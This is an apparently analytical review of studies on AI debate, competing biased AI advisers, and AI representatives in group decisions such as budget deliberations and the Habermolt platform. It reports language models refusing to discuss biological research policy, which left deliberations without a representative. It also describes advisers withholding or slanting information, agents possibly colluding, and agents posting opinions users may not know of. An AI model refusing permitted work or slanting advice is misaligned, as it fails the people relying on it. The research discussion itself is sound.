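The association could instead count a successful challenge as a win for whoever makes it. A losing advocate would then challenge every question. Irving and colleagues point out that a player who is behind benefits from making the result less predictable, and changing the subject of the vote is a good way to do that. They describe a similar problem with debaters who say that a question can't be answered. They want judges to reward this when a debater can justify it, but debate becomes useless if the tactic always works. The experiment with digits also suggests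 that judgments would be less accurate, since the liar did much better when it didn't have to commit to an answer.

The judge would also have to rule on whether the association should build at all. That depends on what its members want, and a judge who rules on it is using agenda power.

The association could avoid some of this by having members propose options and vote on which to include before the advocates debate the fixed list. Each side would still have to defend one answer, and no mediator would control the list. But a list of three or more plans can produce a majority cycle, and a debate between two AIs compares only two plans at a time. Comparing every pair takes three debates for three plans, six for four and 45 for ten, and most residents wouldn't sit through 45.

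## Can several biased advisers add up to a good one?

Developers train AI debaters to win a judge's vote, but a company that builds an AI adviser may care more about what people do after consulting it, such as which drug a doctor prescribes. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who can consult several advisers, each biased in its own way. They prove that she can do nearly as well as with one adviser that fully shared her aims, as long as the biases offset one another and the companies respond to their rivals.

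### Persuading by choosing what to investigate

The proof builds on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how someone can influence a decision just by choosing what information to produce. The theory assumes that the listener knows what the persuader wants and updates her beliefs correctly, so the influence doesn't depend on fooling her.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the idea with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and the prosecutor wants convictions. He chooses an investigation and has to report its result honestly. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. He does better with a less accurate one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that a "guilty" result is right half the time, which is just enough for her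 to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She gets 70 verdicts right, and she would also have got 70 right by acquitting everybody.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a party already holds the facts, and its audience can treat silence as a bad sign. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses what to investigate before he knows the answer, so he has nothing to hide afterwards. A company that trains an AI model is in a similar position to the prosecutor, because it settles how the model will respond before any user asks a question.

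Adding persuaders often helps. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) found that more competition tends to bring out more information when every persuader can run any investigation, including one whose result depends on the others' results. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) showed that without this condition, more competition can increase or decrease the information revealed. It also identified which sets of available investigations guarantee that rivals reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants.

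Even when competition helps, it may not bring out all the relevant information. In a model from *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020), persuaders who each promote their own proposal reveal more as their number grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many persuaders. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), two persuaders together revealed more than one did alone, but still not everything.

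### The game and its condition

Collina and colleagues replace the investigation with a conversation. Each maker first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its AI replies at any point in a conversation, given the information the AI has. Training and releasing a model amounts to such a commitment. The user learns how each AI behaves, then chooses how to question them and how to act on their answers. A particular case comes up only after that, and she and the AIs have different information about it. She talks to each AI in private and picks an option. Every maker's payoff depends on the option she picks and on the facts, whether or not she followed its AI's advice.

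Collina and colleagues look at the Nash equilibria of this game, the situations in which no maker could do better by changing only its own rule. Their main assumption, which they call market alignment, is that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every option a and every possible state of the facts y. Here u(a, y) is how much the user values option a when the facts are y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and U₁ to Uₖ are the values of the k advisers. The weights w₁ to wₖ can't be negative and add up to one. The constant c can be any number, since adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which is best. In words, some weighted mixture of the advisers' aims comes within ε of the user's own.

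Nobody has to know the weights. They appear in the proof, and the user never averages the advisers' answers.

For example, suppose each medical AI is designed both to get patients good treatment and to sell its sponsor's drugs. Each drug has one manufacturer, so a sale for one sponsor is a lost sale for another. If every relevant manufacturer has an AI on the market, the commercial interests cancel out when the AIs' aims are averaged, leaving the doctor's aim of good treatment.

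### An example with two options

Suppose a user has to choose between options P and Q, whose value to her depends on a fact that only the advisers know. The fact puts her in case 1 with 40% probability and in case 2 with 60% probability.

| Case | Option | User | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 1 | Q | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | P | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Q | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

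Both advisers are badly biased, since Adviser 1 prefers P and Adviser 2 prefers Q whatever the facts. But the user's value in every row is exactly the average of theirs, so weighting the advisers equally makes ε 0. In case 1, for example, half of 0.6 plus half of 0.0 is 0.3, and half of 0.4 plus half of 1.0 is 0.7.

Without advice, the user picks P, because case 2 is more likely, and gets 0.54 on average. If she knew the facts, she would get 0.70. Adviser 1 alone would tell her nothing useful, because she already picks the option it prefers.

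Adviser 2 averages only 0.24 when the decision-maker always picks P. If it revealed the facts, she would switch to Q in case 1, and its average would rise to 0.64. It could try to raise its average further by exaggerating the case for Q, but then Adviser 1 would gain by telling her the truth. The game is in equilibrium only when she gets 0.70.

Honest advice raises Adviser 2's average by 0.40 and lowers Adviser 1's by 0.08, from 0.84 to 0.76. The mean of the two changes is 0.16, exactly the user's gain. The proof works the same way. Under the condition, her gain is always a weighted average of the advisers' gains, give or take the error ε. So if honest advice would help her by more than that error allows for, at least one adviser would also gain by giving it.

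If both advisers have Adviser 1's values, any weights that add up to one give 0.6 for P and 0.4 for Q in case 1. Adding a constant raises both numbers equally, so no such combination recovers her preference for Q. Each adviser would be 0.08 worse off giving honest advice, so both can stay silent and leave her with 0.54. If both happened to be honest, neither could mislead her by changing its advice alone, but nothing guarantees that both will be honest.

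### Three versions of the guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which rest on different assumptions about how the user behaves and about other conditions. The shortfall in the table is the most she can lose in any equilibrium. The benchmark in the middle row is choosing with all the advisers' information, and in the other two rows it is having a single adviser that shares her aims.

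| How the user behaves | Extra assumption | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every adviser and makes the best use of their answers | An adviser that shared her aims could show her the best option | 2ε |
| Reports her honest estimates in every round, then usually but not always picks the better option | Her information and the advisers' information overlap | 2ε, plus an error in her estimates, plus a cost for imperfect choices |
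| Tests every adviser, then uses only the best one | None | 2ε |

The assumption in the top row ensures that she acts the same way whichever adviser gives her the best advice. The assumption holds if the advisers can pass on everything they know. If they can't, what she learns from one adviser may combine differently with what the others have told her, and the proof no longer works.

The middle row covers a user who calculates less. She states how good she thinks each option is, the adviser replies with its own estimates, and they repeat this until they roughly agree. Because they could agree and still be wrong, the result assumes that their pieces of information are substitutes, meaning roughly that learning what the adviser knows makes her own knowledge less useful, as when both have seen noisy versions of the same signal.

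This guarantee is too weak to use in practice. With two options, the formulas require about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to be 99% sure that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations may settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The bottom row requires the least, because a user who relies on one adviser has nothing to combine. She finds out how well she would do with each on average and keeps the best, as an employer might test several chatbots before signing a contract. The makers of the advisers she rejects still care what she does, so they have a reason to offer a better one. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, had already shown that someone who picks one persuader out of several can get the full benefit of their information, but under a different assumption, that the persuaders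 are slightly unsure of one another's preferences.

A residents' association would struggle to copy the trial period. It decides once what to build on the vacant site, so it can't measure how well its decisions turn out under each adviser. It could ask how other associations fared with the same AI, if they faced similar choices.

### Advisers that ignore their rivals

Hearing from several biased advisers is not enough if each maker behaves as though its AI were the only one. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge scores 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores only when the judge convicts, and the defence lawyer only when she acquits. Their scores always add up to hers, so the condition that the advisers' combined interests match the judge's holds exactly.

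The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no other information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the largest share that still leaves the judge willing to acquit. Using both reports, the judge averages 5/3 points, the same as if she had convicted everybody. Perfect verdicts would score 2.

A residents' association that runs two ordinary AI mediators side by side may be in this judge's position, because neither company will retrain its model to win over ninety people. The association benefits from competition only if the companies have already been competing for users with aims like its own.

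### Testing whether the mixture exists

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 mini score the actions in 1,000 ethical scenarios from 0 to 100, with a prompt telling it to use common sense. These scores stood in for the user's values. The researchers then reworded the prompt 100 times to create 100 slightly different advisers. In a second test, the user's values were people's average ratings of films, and the advisers came from 100 versions of a prompt about an ordinary film viewer.

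On ethics, the best mixture of all 100 advisers had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. On films, it had 71% to 75% less, depending on whether the weights had to add up to one. Results were similar with more varied characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

The ethics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because one model supplied both the user's values and the advisers' values. The film ratings came from people, but a single model again supplied the advisers. The tests also measured average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error for any option in any state. A mixture could match a person on most questions and fail badly on the one she has to decide.

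The film test also casts doubt on one reason for expecting the condition to hold. If every maker tries to match the user's values and errs at random, the errors should cancel out as the number of advisers grows. By Collina and colleagues' formula, 355 such advisers would give a 95% chance of getting ε down to 0.1 when there are three options and ten possible states. But a simple average of the film advisers did worse than the best single adviser, so their errors probably ran in the same direction instead of cancelling.

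A third test compared the answers of individual Americans in Pew Research Center surveys with those of nine language models. On the four sets of questions the researchers present, with 50 people sampled for each, the best mixture of models matched people's answers better than any single model did, and the error generally fell as they added models. This is the most relevant test because both the opinions and the differences between models were real. The models date from 2023 or earlier, though, and newer ones may differ from one another more or less than these did.

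Finally, the researchers simulated the version of the game in which the user picks one adviser. Each adviser started with the advice that suited it best. The advisers she had not picked then took turns switching to any advice that would win her over and leave them better off, until no such switch remained. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. She never did worse than the theorem predicts, and usually did better. Adding a second adviser helped her a lot in most of the games.

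The simulated advisers were tables of numbers, and no language model or person took part, so the simulations confirm the mathematics and give some idea of how cautious the bound is. They can't show whether AI companies behave this way.

### One answer for everybody

The theory so far assumes one user with one set of aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users who want different things. The result depends on whether each maker can treat users differently.

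If it can, a version of the guarantee holds for every user, provided that the makers' aims split into a separate part for each user and each user's aims are close to a weighted mixture of the parts that concern her. A maker can then win over one user without changing what it tells anyone else.

If every user gets the same AI, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose two companies know a fact that two users need. The first company gets 0.25 if the first user acts on the fact and 0.75 if the second user doesn't learn it. The second company has the same payoffs with the users swapped. When the companies can talk to each user privately, each tells the user it wants to inform, so both users learn the fact. When a company has to tell both users the same thing, it gets 0.25 for speaking up and 0.75 for staying silent, so neither company says anything.

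The result gives some support to personal AI advocates, because they can tell each person something different, while an AI mediator that writes one statement for a whole group has to tell everybody the same thing. Rival mediators could still be safe under a stricter condition, in which each maker's aims are a mixture of the users' own aims and each maker can reveal everything it knows. But a new member with unusual preferences could then undo the guarantee for everybody. Collina and colleagues checked the stricter condition and the looser one on the polling data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the makers. The stricter condition fitted worse, with errors about 40% larger.

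Even the result for personal advisers doesn't apply to a vote, because it assumes that each user's outcome depends only on her own choice, as when two doctors prescribe for different patients. The residents share one site, so a member may receive perfect advice, vote for the clinic and still get an arts centre because the others voted for it.

Treating the association as a single user doesn't work either, because the ninety residents' majority preferences form a cycle, which no single set of values can match. Averaging the residents' values would avoid the cycle, but it requires comparing how strongly different people feel.

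Competition can still help members get the facts right. The two advisers in the example would suit a user who prefers Q in case 1. They would also suit a user who shares Adviser 1's preference for P, because all the weight can go on Adviser 1. Both users could learn what they need and still disagree about what to build.

The theory also gives no protection against framing, the influence that makes a single mediator worrying, because its advisers can change what the user believes but not how much weight she gives each consideration. In the theory, the user also knows every option from the start. If the clinic were missing from the list, the guarantee would cover only the best choice among the other plans.

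### When no adviser leans the right way

Suppose the options include leaving the site empty, but there are only two advisers, one that wants a clinic and one that wants an arts centre. A resident who cares about the old oak trees would rather build nothing.

| | Clinic | Arts centre | Empty site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's adviser | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arts centre's adviser | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Resident | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

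Any mixture of the two advisers scores the empty site at 0 and each building at 0 or more, and adding a constant shifts all three scores equally, so the empty site can never score higher than either building. Adding more advisers doesn't help if they all favor building something.

Adding a third adviser that values only the empty site would solve the problem, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 on the three advisers. The third can be as one-sided as the other two. An association may therefore gain more from an adviser who adds a missing point of view than from making its existing advisers less biased. But somebody has to notice what is missing, and whoever chooses the advisers decides which points of view get an advocate.

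## One AI representative per person against a single AI: the pluralistic agents experiment

If every member of a group has their own AI advocate, nobody has to decide which points of view deserve one. A resident who cares about the oak trees gets an advocate even if nobody else thinks the trees matter. The best-known argument for personal advocates concerns online shopping and search, but much of it also applies to group decisions. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have since tested a version of the idea on policy questions.

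### Representatives and go-betweens

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the companies that run today's search engines, shops and social networks to run most of the AI agents that will soon read, buy and negotiate for people. These platform agents would work for the companies. They instead propose agent advocates, which act only for their users and could run on a user's own computer or in a private cloud.

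Kapoor and colleagues start their argument from how intermediaries differ. A representative, such as a lawyer, acts for one party, while a go-between, such as a matchmaker, moves back and forth among several. Intermediaries also differ in whose interests they serve, and in whether they only pass messages along or decide what the parties can do. The paper describes today's platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and set the terms. It argues that such a go-between has arbitrary power over two people who can reach each other only through it, and that they avoid this power if each has a loyal representative.

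An AI mediator is designed to be a go-between. People who used the Habermas Machine learned about one another's views only through its statements, so it set the terms of their exchange even though it had nothing to sell. Advocates would give people another way to learn those views. But Kapoor and colleagues accept that advocates in a market would still need some matchmaking service, which they could monitor and replace if it behaved badly. A group that needs a single text, though, needs a writer, and it can't easily replace one halfway through.

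They also concede that nobody knows how to make an AI agent reliably loyal, that advocates might collude with one another, and that a company selling loyal agents could later change its mind.

### How the agents write a budget

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, gave each person an AI representative called a pluralistic agent. The agent interviews the person by listing the priorities for a budget, asking how to divide the money among them, and asking two follow-up questions. Five representatives then discuss the budget in rounds, each sending one message per round. After every round, an agent called the Policy Writer drafts a budget, and the representatives can object to it in the next round. The draft after the last round is final, without a vote.

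The researchers wrote six topics on AI policy, each with four priorities. The priorities for privacy, for example, were asking for people's consent before using their data, limiting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and letting people own their data and be paid for it. In earlier runs, the groups had produced rules in ordinary language, but they agreed so quickly that the researchers switched to budgets, where more for one priority means less for another.

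Language models played most of the people as well as their representatives. The researchers had a model write life stories for 368 simulated people whose ages, genders and occupations matched the American population. Each simulated person stated a preferred budget before the discussion. The researchers started 6,000 deliberations and dropped 53 because a model refused to discuss biological research. Dropping so few barely affects the experiment, but in real use a refusal like this would leave a member without a representative.

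### Measuring whose budget won

To measure influence, Anthis and colleagues compared the budget a simulated person wanted with the budget the group ended up with. If p₁ to p₄ are the person's percentages and g₁ to g₄ are the group's, then

similarity = 100 − ½ (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

The sum is halved because it counts each point moved from one priority to another twice. Suppose someone wants to split the privacy budget 40–30–20–10 and the group settles on 25–35–20–20. The differences are 15, 5, 0 and 10, which add up to 30. Half of that is 15, so the similarity is 100 − 15 = 85. Both budgets put 85% of the money in the same places.

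A high score doesn't prove that a representative had any effect, since ordinary opinions will be close to most budgets. The researchers therefore randomly assigned each representative's instructions, model and place in the speaking order, so average differences in similarity must come from those settings.

In a second set of 6,000 deliberations, every representative used a model from Google's Gemini family. The final budget was on average 75.0% similar to what a participant wanted, compared with 68.8% for budgets from groups the participant had not joined. Being represented therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 percentage points, which is a useful scale for judging the other effects.

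### What gave a representative more influence

In the main experiment, representatives had more influence when the person they represented told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific percentages, and when they spoke later in each round. Telling them to argue more logically or more emotionally made no significant difference. The Gemini experiment replicated these results. The table gives the effect sizes from that experiment, with those for length and cooperativeness scaled to the full range tested.

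| Setting | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of about 100 words, not 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative, not most | 3.1 |
| Asks for the person's exact percentages, not none | 2.5 |
| Asks for more than the person wants, not for any numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaks fifth, not first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model, not the least | 1.3 |

If these effects simply added up, a wordy, stubborn representative that quoted exact figures and spoke last would get nearly 11 points closer to what its person wanted than one with the opposite settings on the same model. That is more than the average benefit of having a representative.

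In the main experiment, representatives who asked for more than their person wanted did significantly worse than those who gave the true figures. In the Gemini experiment, they did no better. This is reassuring, but the exaggerators all followed one fairly crude instruction, and a person with something at stake might think of a subtler one.

The main experiment used models from five companies, and the gap in influence between the best and worst was wider than among the Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the others, and Mistral Large had less. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly from one another.

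Stubbornness does not always help. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, and instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales. A likely reason for the difference is that a buyer can walk away from a stubborn seller, while the Policy Writer has to write a budget that reflects what all five representatives have said. Stubbornness may therefore help more in group decisions than in markets.

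### First and last speakers

The advantage of speaking last seems to come from the Policy Writer, which starts drafting as soon as the fifth representative has finished. It may be giving more weight to the latest message, as people did in the framing experiments.

Groups that vote show the opposite pattern. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then took the majority's answer. When the two sides started with different answers and the group chose one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Each later speaker read the earlier messages before answering, so the first speaker could persuade the others before they voted. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025)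 also found that the first speaker shifted the other agents' attitudes towards its own on topics such as abortion, but the effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

An organiser who knows that order matters therefore still doesn't know which position is best, and would have to test the particular arrangement.

### What 746 people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues then recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They excluded 68 people who failed an attention check, leaving 746. Each person went through three processes in random order, with a different topic for each.

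In direct discussion, the person joined the chat and argued with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In the representative process, an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the chat. In the single-AI process, the Policy Writer interviewed the person, read four mock interviews with simulated people, and wrote the budget alone.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated direct discussion 7.6, the representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They also rated each process while it was running and answered questionnaires about satisfaction and fairness afterward. The table shows how far direct discussion and the representative scored above the single AI, in standard deviations, and how much of direct discussion's lead the representative matched.

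| Measure | Representative's lead | Direct discussion's lead | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, compared at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness, after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues report the 68% and the 82%. The other two shares are calculated from their rounded results, and beside them the 68% looks like the most favourable of three satisfaction figures. The fairness result is more robust, because ratings of the representative and of direct discussion did not differ significantly.

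People preferred taking part to being represented by an AI, and preferred being represented to leaving everything to a single AI. The wording of the final comparison may have contributed to the second preference. It described the representative as an agent "who advocated for your views" and the single AI as one that reasoned "without any additional input", although both had interviewed the participant. Participants gave the same order in the questionnaires after each process, which were worded differently, so the second preference is probably real, though perhaps smaller than the final ratings suggest.

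Participants' comments partly explain the appeal of being represented. Some people were glad to have an accurate spokesperson, and some found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in the direct discussion. Others felt they had lost control, and one wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled". People whose representatives happened to be less cooperative were more likely than average to prefer being represented to taking part.

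### Ratings that can't detect capture

*Project Deal* is the clearest evidence that people can be satisfied with an AI advocate that gets them a worse deal. In two of the four versions of its market, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent built on a weaker model. Agents on the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated deals by the two kinds of agent about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these markets and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred what the weaker one had got them. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

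The same could happen with a budget. Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether each process was free of bias and based on accurate information, but participants have little way of knowing either. A participant can see whether her representative spoke up, but not how the Policy Writer would have treated the same messages in a different order or what another writer would have written from them.

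None of the four ratings measures whether a representative got people a budget closer to what they wanted than the single AI did. The simulated deliberations can't show this either, because all of them used representatives. The study gives good evidence that people like having an advocate, but no direct evidence that an advocate reduces a mediator's influence over the result.

The other members of each group were also simulated, so no real person lost when a participant's representative did well. Real neighbours who disagree about a vacant site might be unhappy to learn that one of them had told an agent to be as uncooperative as possible. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare being represented by an AI with a discussion among people, they were evenly split.

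After each process, participants again said how they wanted the money divided. Their answers moved by an average of 13.9 points after the representative's discussion and 15.4 points after a discussion they took part in themselves. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, because no group answered twice without a discussion in between. But if the rest came from reading the discussion, the agents' text had some framing power even over people who took no part in it.

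### The four budget lines and the single writer

The representatives could argue over how to divide the money, but only among the four priorities the researchers had listed. On AI in biological research, the list included both tighter and fewer restrictions. On privacy, all four priorities protected people's data in some way. If someone thought existing privacy rules were already too strict, her representative would still have had to divide 100% of the money among protections she didn't want, however well it argued.

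Anthis and colleagues worded the priorities partly so that simulated people would spread their money fairly evenly across each set of four. That was sensible for an experiment that needed disagreement, but it also means they could shift support between priorities by rewording them. The interviewing agent then showed each person the list before asking for an opinion, so nobody could first describe the issue in their own terms.

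The Policy Writer had a good deal of freedom within these limits. Its instructions were to make real changes in each new draft, usually moving at least one priority by ten points or more unless the group clearly favoured the current version. These instructions also applied to the final draft, which no representative could respond to. A ten-point move in that draft could outweigh the 6.2 points people gained on average from being represented.

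The representatives worked as critics of one writer. They could catch a misreading of their person's views in an early draft, as participants' critiques could with the Habermas Machine. But the Habermas Machine's participants also ranked the statements, while here nobody could choose a different text. In the study with human participants, the representatives and the Policy Writer all ran on the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and may have shared its blind spots.

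### What it would cost to make representatives equal

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines agentic inequality as the gaps in power that could arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number. Giving each person one agent equalizes the number, provided nobody can register twice, but quality is harder to equalize. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two remedies that supporters of AI agents have proposed, a basic service for everybody and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability, and predicts that neither will be easy to achieve. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest matching agents by ability. Matching could work in a market, where a seller can look for another buyer, but a residents' association can't exclude a member because her agent is more capable than the others.

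A word limit is the simplest way to equalise the representatives, and it would remove one of the largest effects in the table. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting an AI's length and speed also removed its advantage over human debaters. But a word limit disadvantages people with complicated views. In the study with human participants, most of the representatives' messages were 5 to 15 words long, which is enough to make a demand and give one reason but hardly enough to answer somebody else's reason.

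A random speaking order gives everyone the same chance of speaking last, but somebody still does, and a group that decides only once has no later draws to even out the luck. Changing the order every round would help, though the last round would still have a last speaker. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each representative a fixed number of messages to use whenever it likes. They haven't tested this, and representatives might all save a message for the final minute, as bidders do in some online auctions. If the group is deciding on a budget, the Policy Writer could instead draft it several times from the same messages in shuffled orders and average the results. This takes some computing time, and it doesn't work for a written statement because sentences can't be averaged.

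Giving everyone the same model would remove the gap between companies' models, but in the Gemini experiment a person's instructions mattered more than the choice of model, so the organisers would have to give everyone the same instructions too. Anthis and colleagues point out that someone with detailed, strongly held views may have good reason to want a more forceful representative, which equal instructions would rule out. If people instead choose their own instructions and learn that uncooperative representatives do better, everyone has a reason to ask for one, and then nobody gains an edge.

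Xu and colleagues give some idea of what a group could lose that way. When they told the two weaker models to be less agreeable, the stronger model lost influence and the groups' accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Telling only the stronger model to be less agreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Stubbornness helped when the stubborn agent was more often right, but a group dividing a budget usually can't tell in advance which agent that is.

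A common model also conflicts with the reason for having advocates. If the organisers choose the model, write its instructions and run it on their own computers, they control the members' representatives, which is close to what Kapoor and colleagues meant by a platform agent. If members bring their own agents, they keep control of them, but inequalities between members carry over to the agents. As a compromise, an association could offer a free standard agent and let members replace it, though the members most likely to do so would be those with the most money, time or interest in the outcome.

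The group could also rely less on the agents. Members could write down their preferred budgets before the discussion, as the simulated people did, and publish the average beside the final draft. If the average gave consent 30% and the Policy Writer gave it 45%, members could ask which argument had justified the change. The average counts everyone equally, however long their agent talked. It would be a poor way to make the decision itself, because members could exaggerate their preferences to shift it and no argument could change the result.

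## AI representatives that write and rank the drafts: Habermolt

In the experiments by Anthis and colleagues, everyone had a representative, but a single Policy Writer wrote every draft. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where the representatives write the drafts themselves and then rank them. At the time of the paper, the site's 159 AI agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

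### From an interview to a winning statement

A new user chats with an agent, which asks about their values and saves what it learns in a text document that serves as its memory. Users can have Habermolt run the agent or connect their own. They decide how often the agent looks for new deliberations. Each time, it joins the ones where it judges that it knows enough about its user and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. The user may not know it has done this.

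Users can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and it interviews them about the topic first. In a comparison of 906 opinions, only 33 came from such an interview, while 766 came from Habermolt's agents acting on their own and 107 from agents that users ran elsewhere.

An agent in a deliberation can read everyone's opinions. If it judges that the candidate statements leave out an important position, it can write another statement. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method uses the rankings to pick the group's statement.

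This means a central model no longer writes the drafts. With the Habermas Machine, a participant could raise an objection missing from the drafts only in a critique. On Habermolt, an agent representing a resident who cares about the oak trees could propose leaving the site empty, and the other agents would have to rank that proposal. The agents can also check a claim about what most people want, because they have read the opinions.

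The platform's standard instructions weaken this protection. They tell an agent writing a statement to look for common ground and take a position that "most participants can support". An agent that notices a neglected minority view is therefore instructed to write for the majority.

Whoever starts a deliberation sets its question and can close the deliberation at any time. The winning statement can change whenever an agent adds a draft or a user edits something, so the creator could wait until a statement they prefer is ahead and then close the deliberation. Letting the agents write the statements does not limit this agenda power.

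### Statements that arrive late

When a statement arrives after some agents have voted, Habermolt inserts it at the middle of each of their rankings and counts again. The agents can move it on a later visit. Low and colleagues call this "an unbiased starting position". This placement treats each ballot fairly, but it can still decide the result.

Suppose the rankings of the three plans by the ninety residents' agents form a cycle, and a late agent proposes leaving the site empty (E). Each ranking already has a plan in the middle, so E has to go just above or just below that plan.

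| Agents | Ranking before | E just above the middle plan | E just below the middle plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A>B>C | A>E>B>C | A>B>E>C |
| 30 | B>C>A | B>E>C>A | B>C>E>A |
| 30 | C>A>B | C>E>A>B | C>A>E>B |

Leaving aside the ballot of E's author, E beats every plan by 60 to 30 if it is placed just above the middle of each ballot, and loses to every plan by the same margin if it is placed just below. E can therefore become the group's statement before any of the ninety agents has compared it with another statement. The problem is worst in small, evenly divided groups. When the pool holds an even number of statements, a new statement is placed exactly halfway and can't beat all the others.

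Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking on record for each agent in each deliberation, which they present as a sign that revisions are rare. If agents seldom rank a second time, the placeholder is rarely replaced by a real judgement and works as a permanent vote. A safer rule would keep a new statement out of the count until most agents had ranked it.

### Ten ways to write one statement

Low and colleagues worried that an agent trying to write the winning statement might distort its user's view. To see how much this mattered, they took ten of the site's deliberations and produced a joint statement for each in ten different ways.

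The judges were GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which had written any of the statements. For each agent in a deliberation, a judge read the agent's opinion and its record of its user, then chose between a method's statement and a summary that a single AI had written in one go. The judge chose twice, with the order of the two texts reversed, and its verdict counted only if both choices matched. A method's representativeness is the share of counted verdicts that favored its statement. The single AI's summary scores 0.50 by definition, because it would tie with itself.

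The judges also rated how usable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something that reads like legislation. The table shows seven of the ten methods.

| Method | Representativeness (GPT judge) | Representativeness (Claude judge) | Usability (GPT judge) | Usability (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank; Schulze method (Habermolt) | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
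| Same drafts and rankings; Bradley–Terry scores | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Single AI, asked for the majority's position | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single AI, asked to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Single AI, asked for a strong position | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Single AI writes 15 drafts; agents rank | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Agents write from their own user's view; agents rank | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

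Habermolt's own method was the most representative under both judges. When one AI wrote fifteen drafts and the agents only ranked them, the winning statement did worse than the single AI's summary. The three methods missing from the table scored between 0.11 and 0.42.

The last row is evidence against the idea that a group gets a more representative statement when its representatives write the drafts. Agents wrote those drafts too, each starting from its own user's opinion, and the winners scored about as badly as the winners among the centrally written drafts. The instructions for the drafts may matter more than who writes them. Habermolt asks its agents for common ground, whereas the researchers asked the central model for fifteen statements that would each "appeal to a different coalition". A statement that appeals to one coalition will probably lose to a summary of the majority's position,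 whoever writes it. A fairer test would be to ask one AI for fifteen attempts at common ground, which is closer to how the Habermas Machine works.

Agents had also written and ranked Habermolt's statements over weeks, while the other methods that used drafts generated theirs for the experiment. Ten deliberations is a small sample, and no person judged any of the statements. The judges relied on the agents' accounts of their users, so if an agent had misunderstood its user, a statement that repeated the misunderstanding would look representative.

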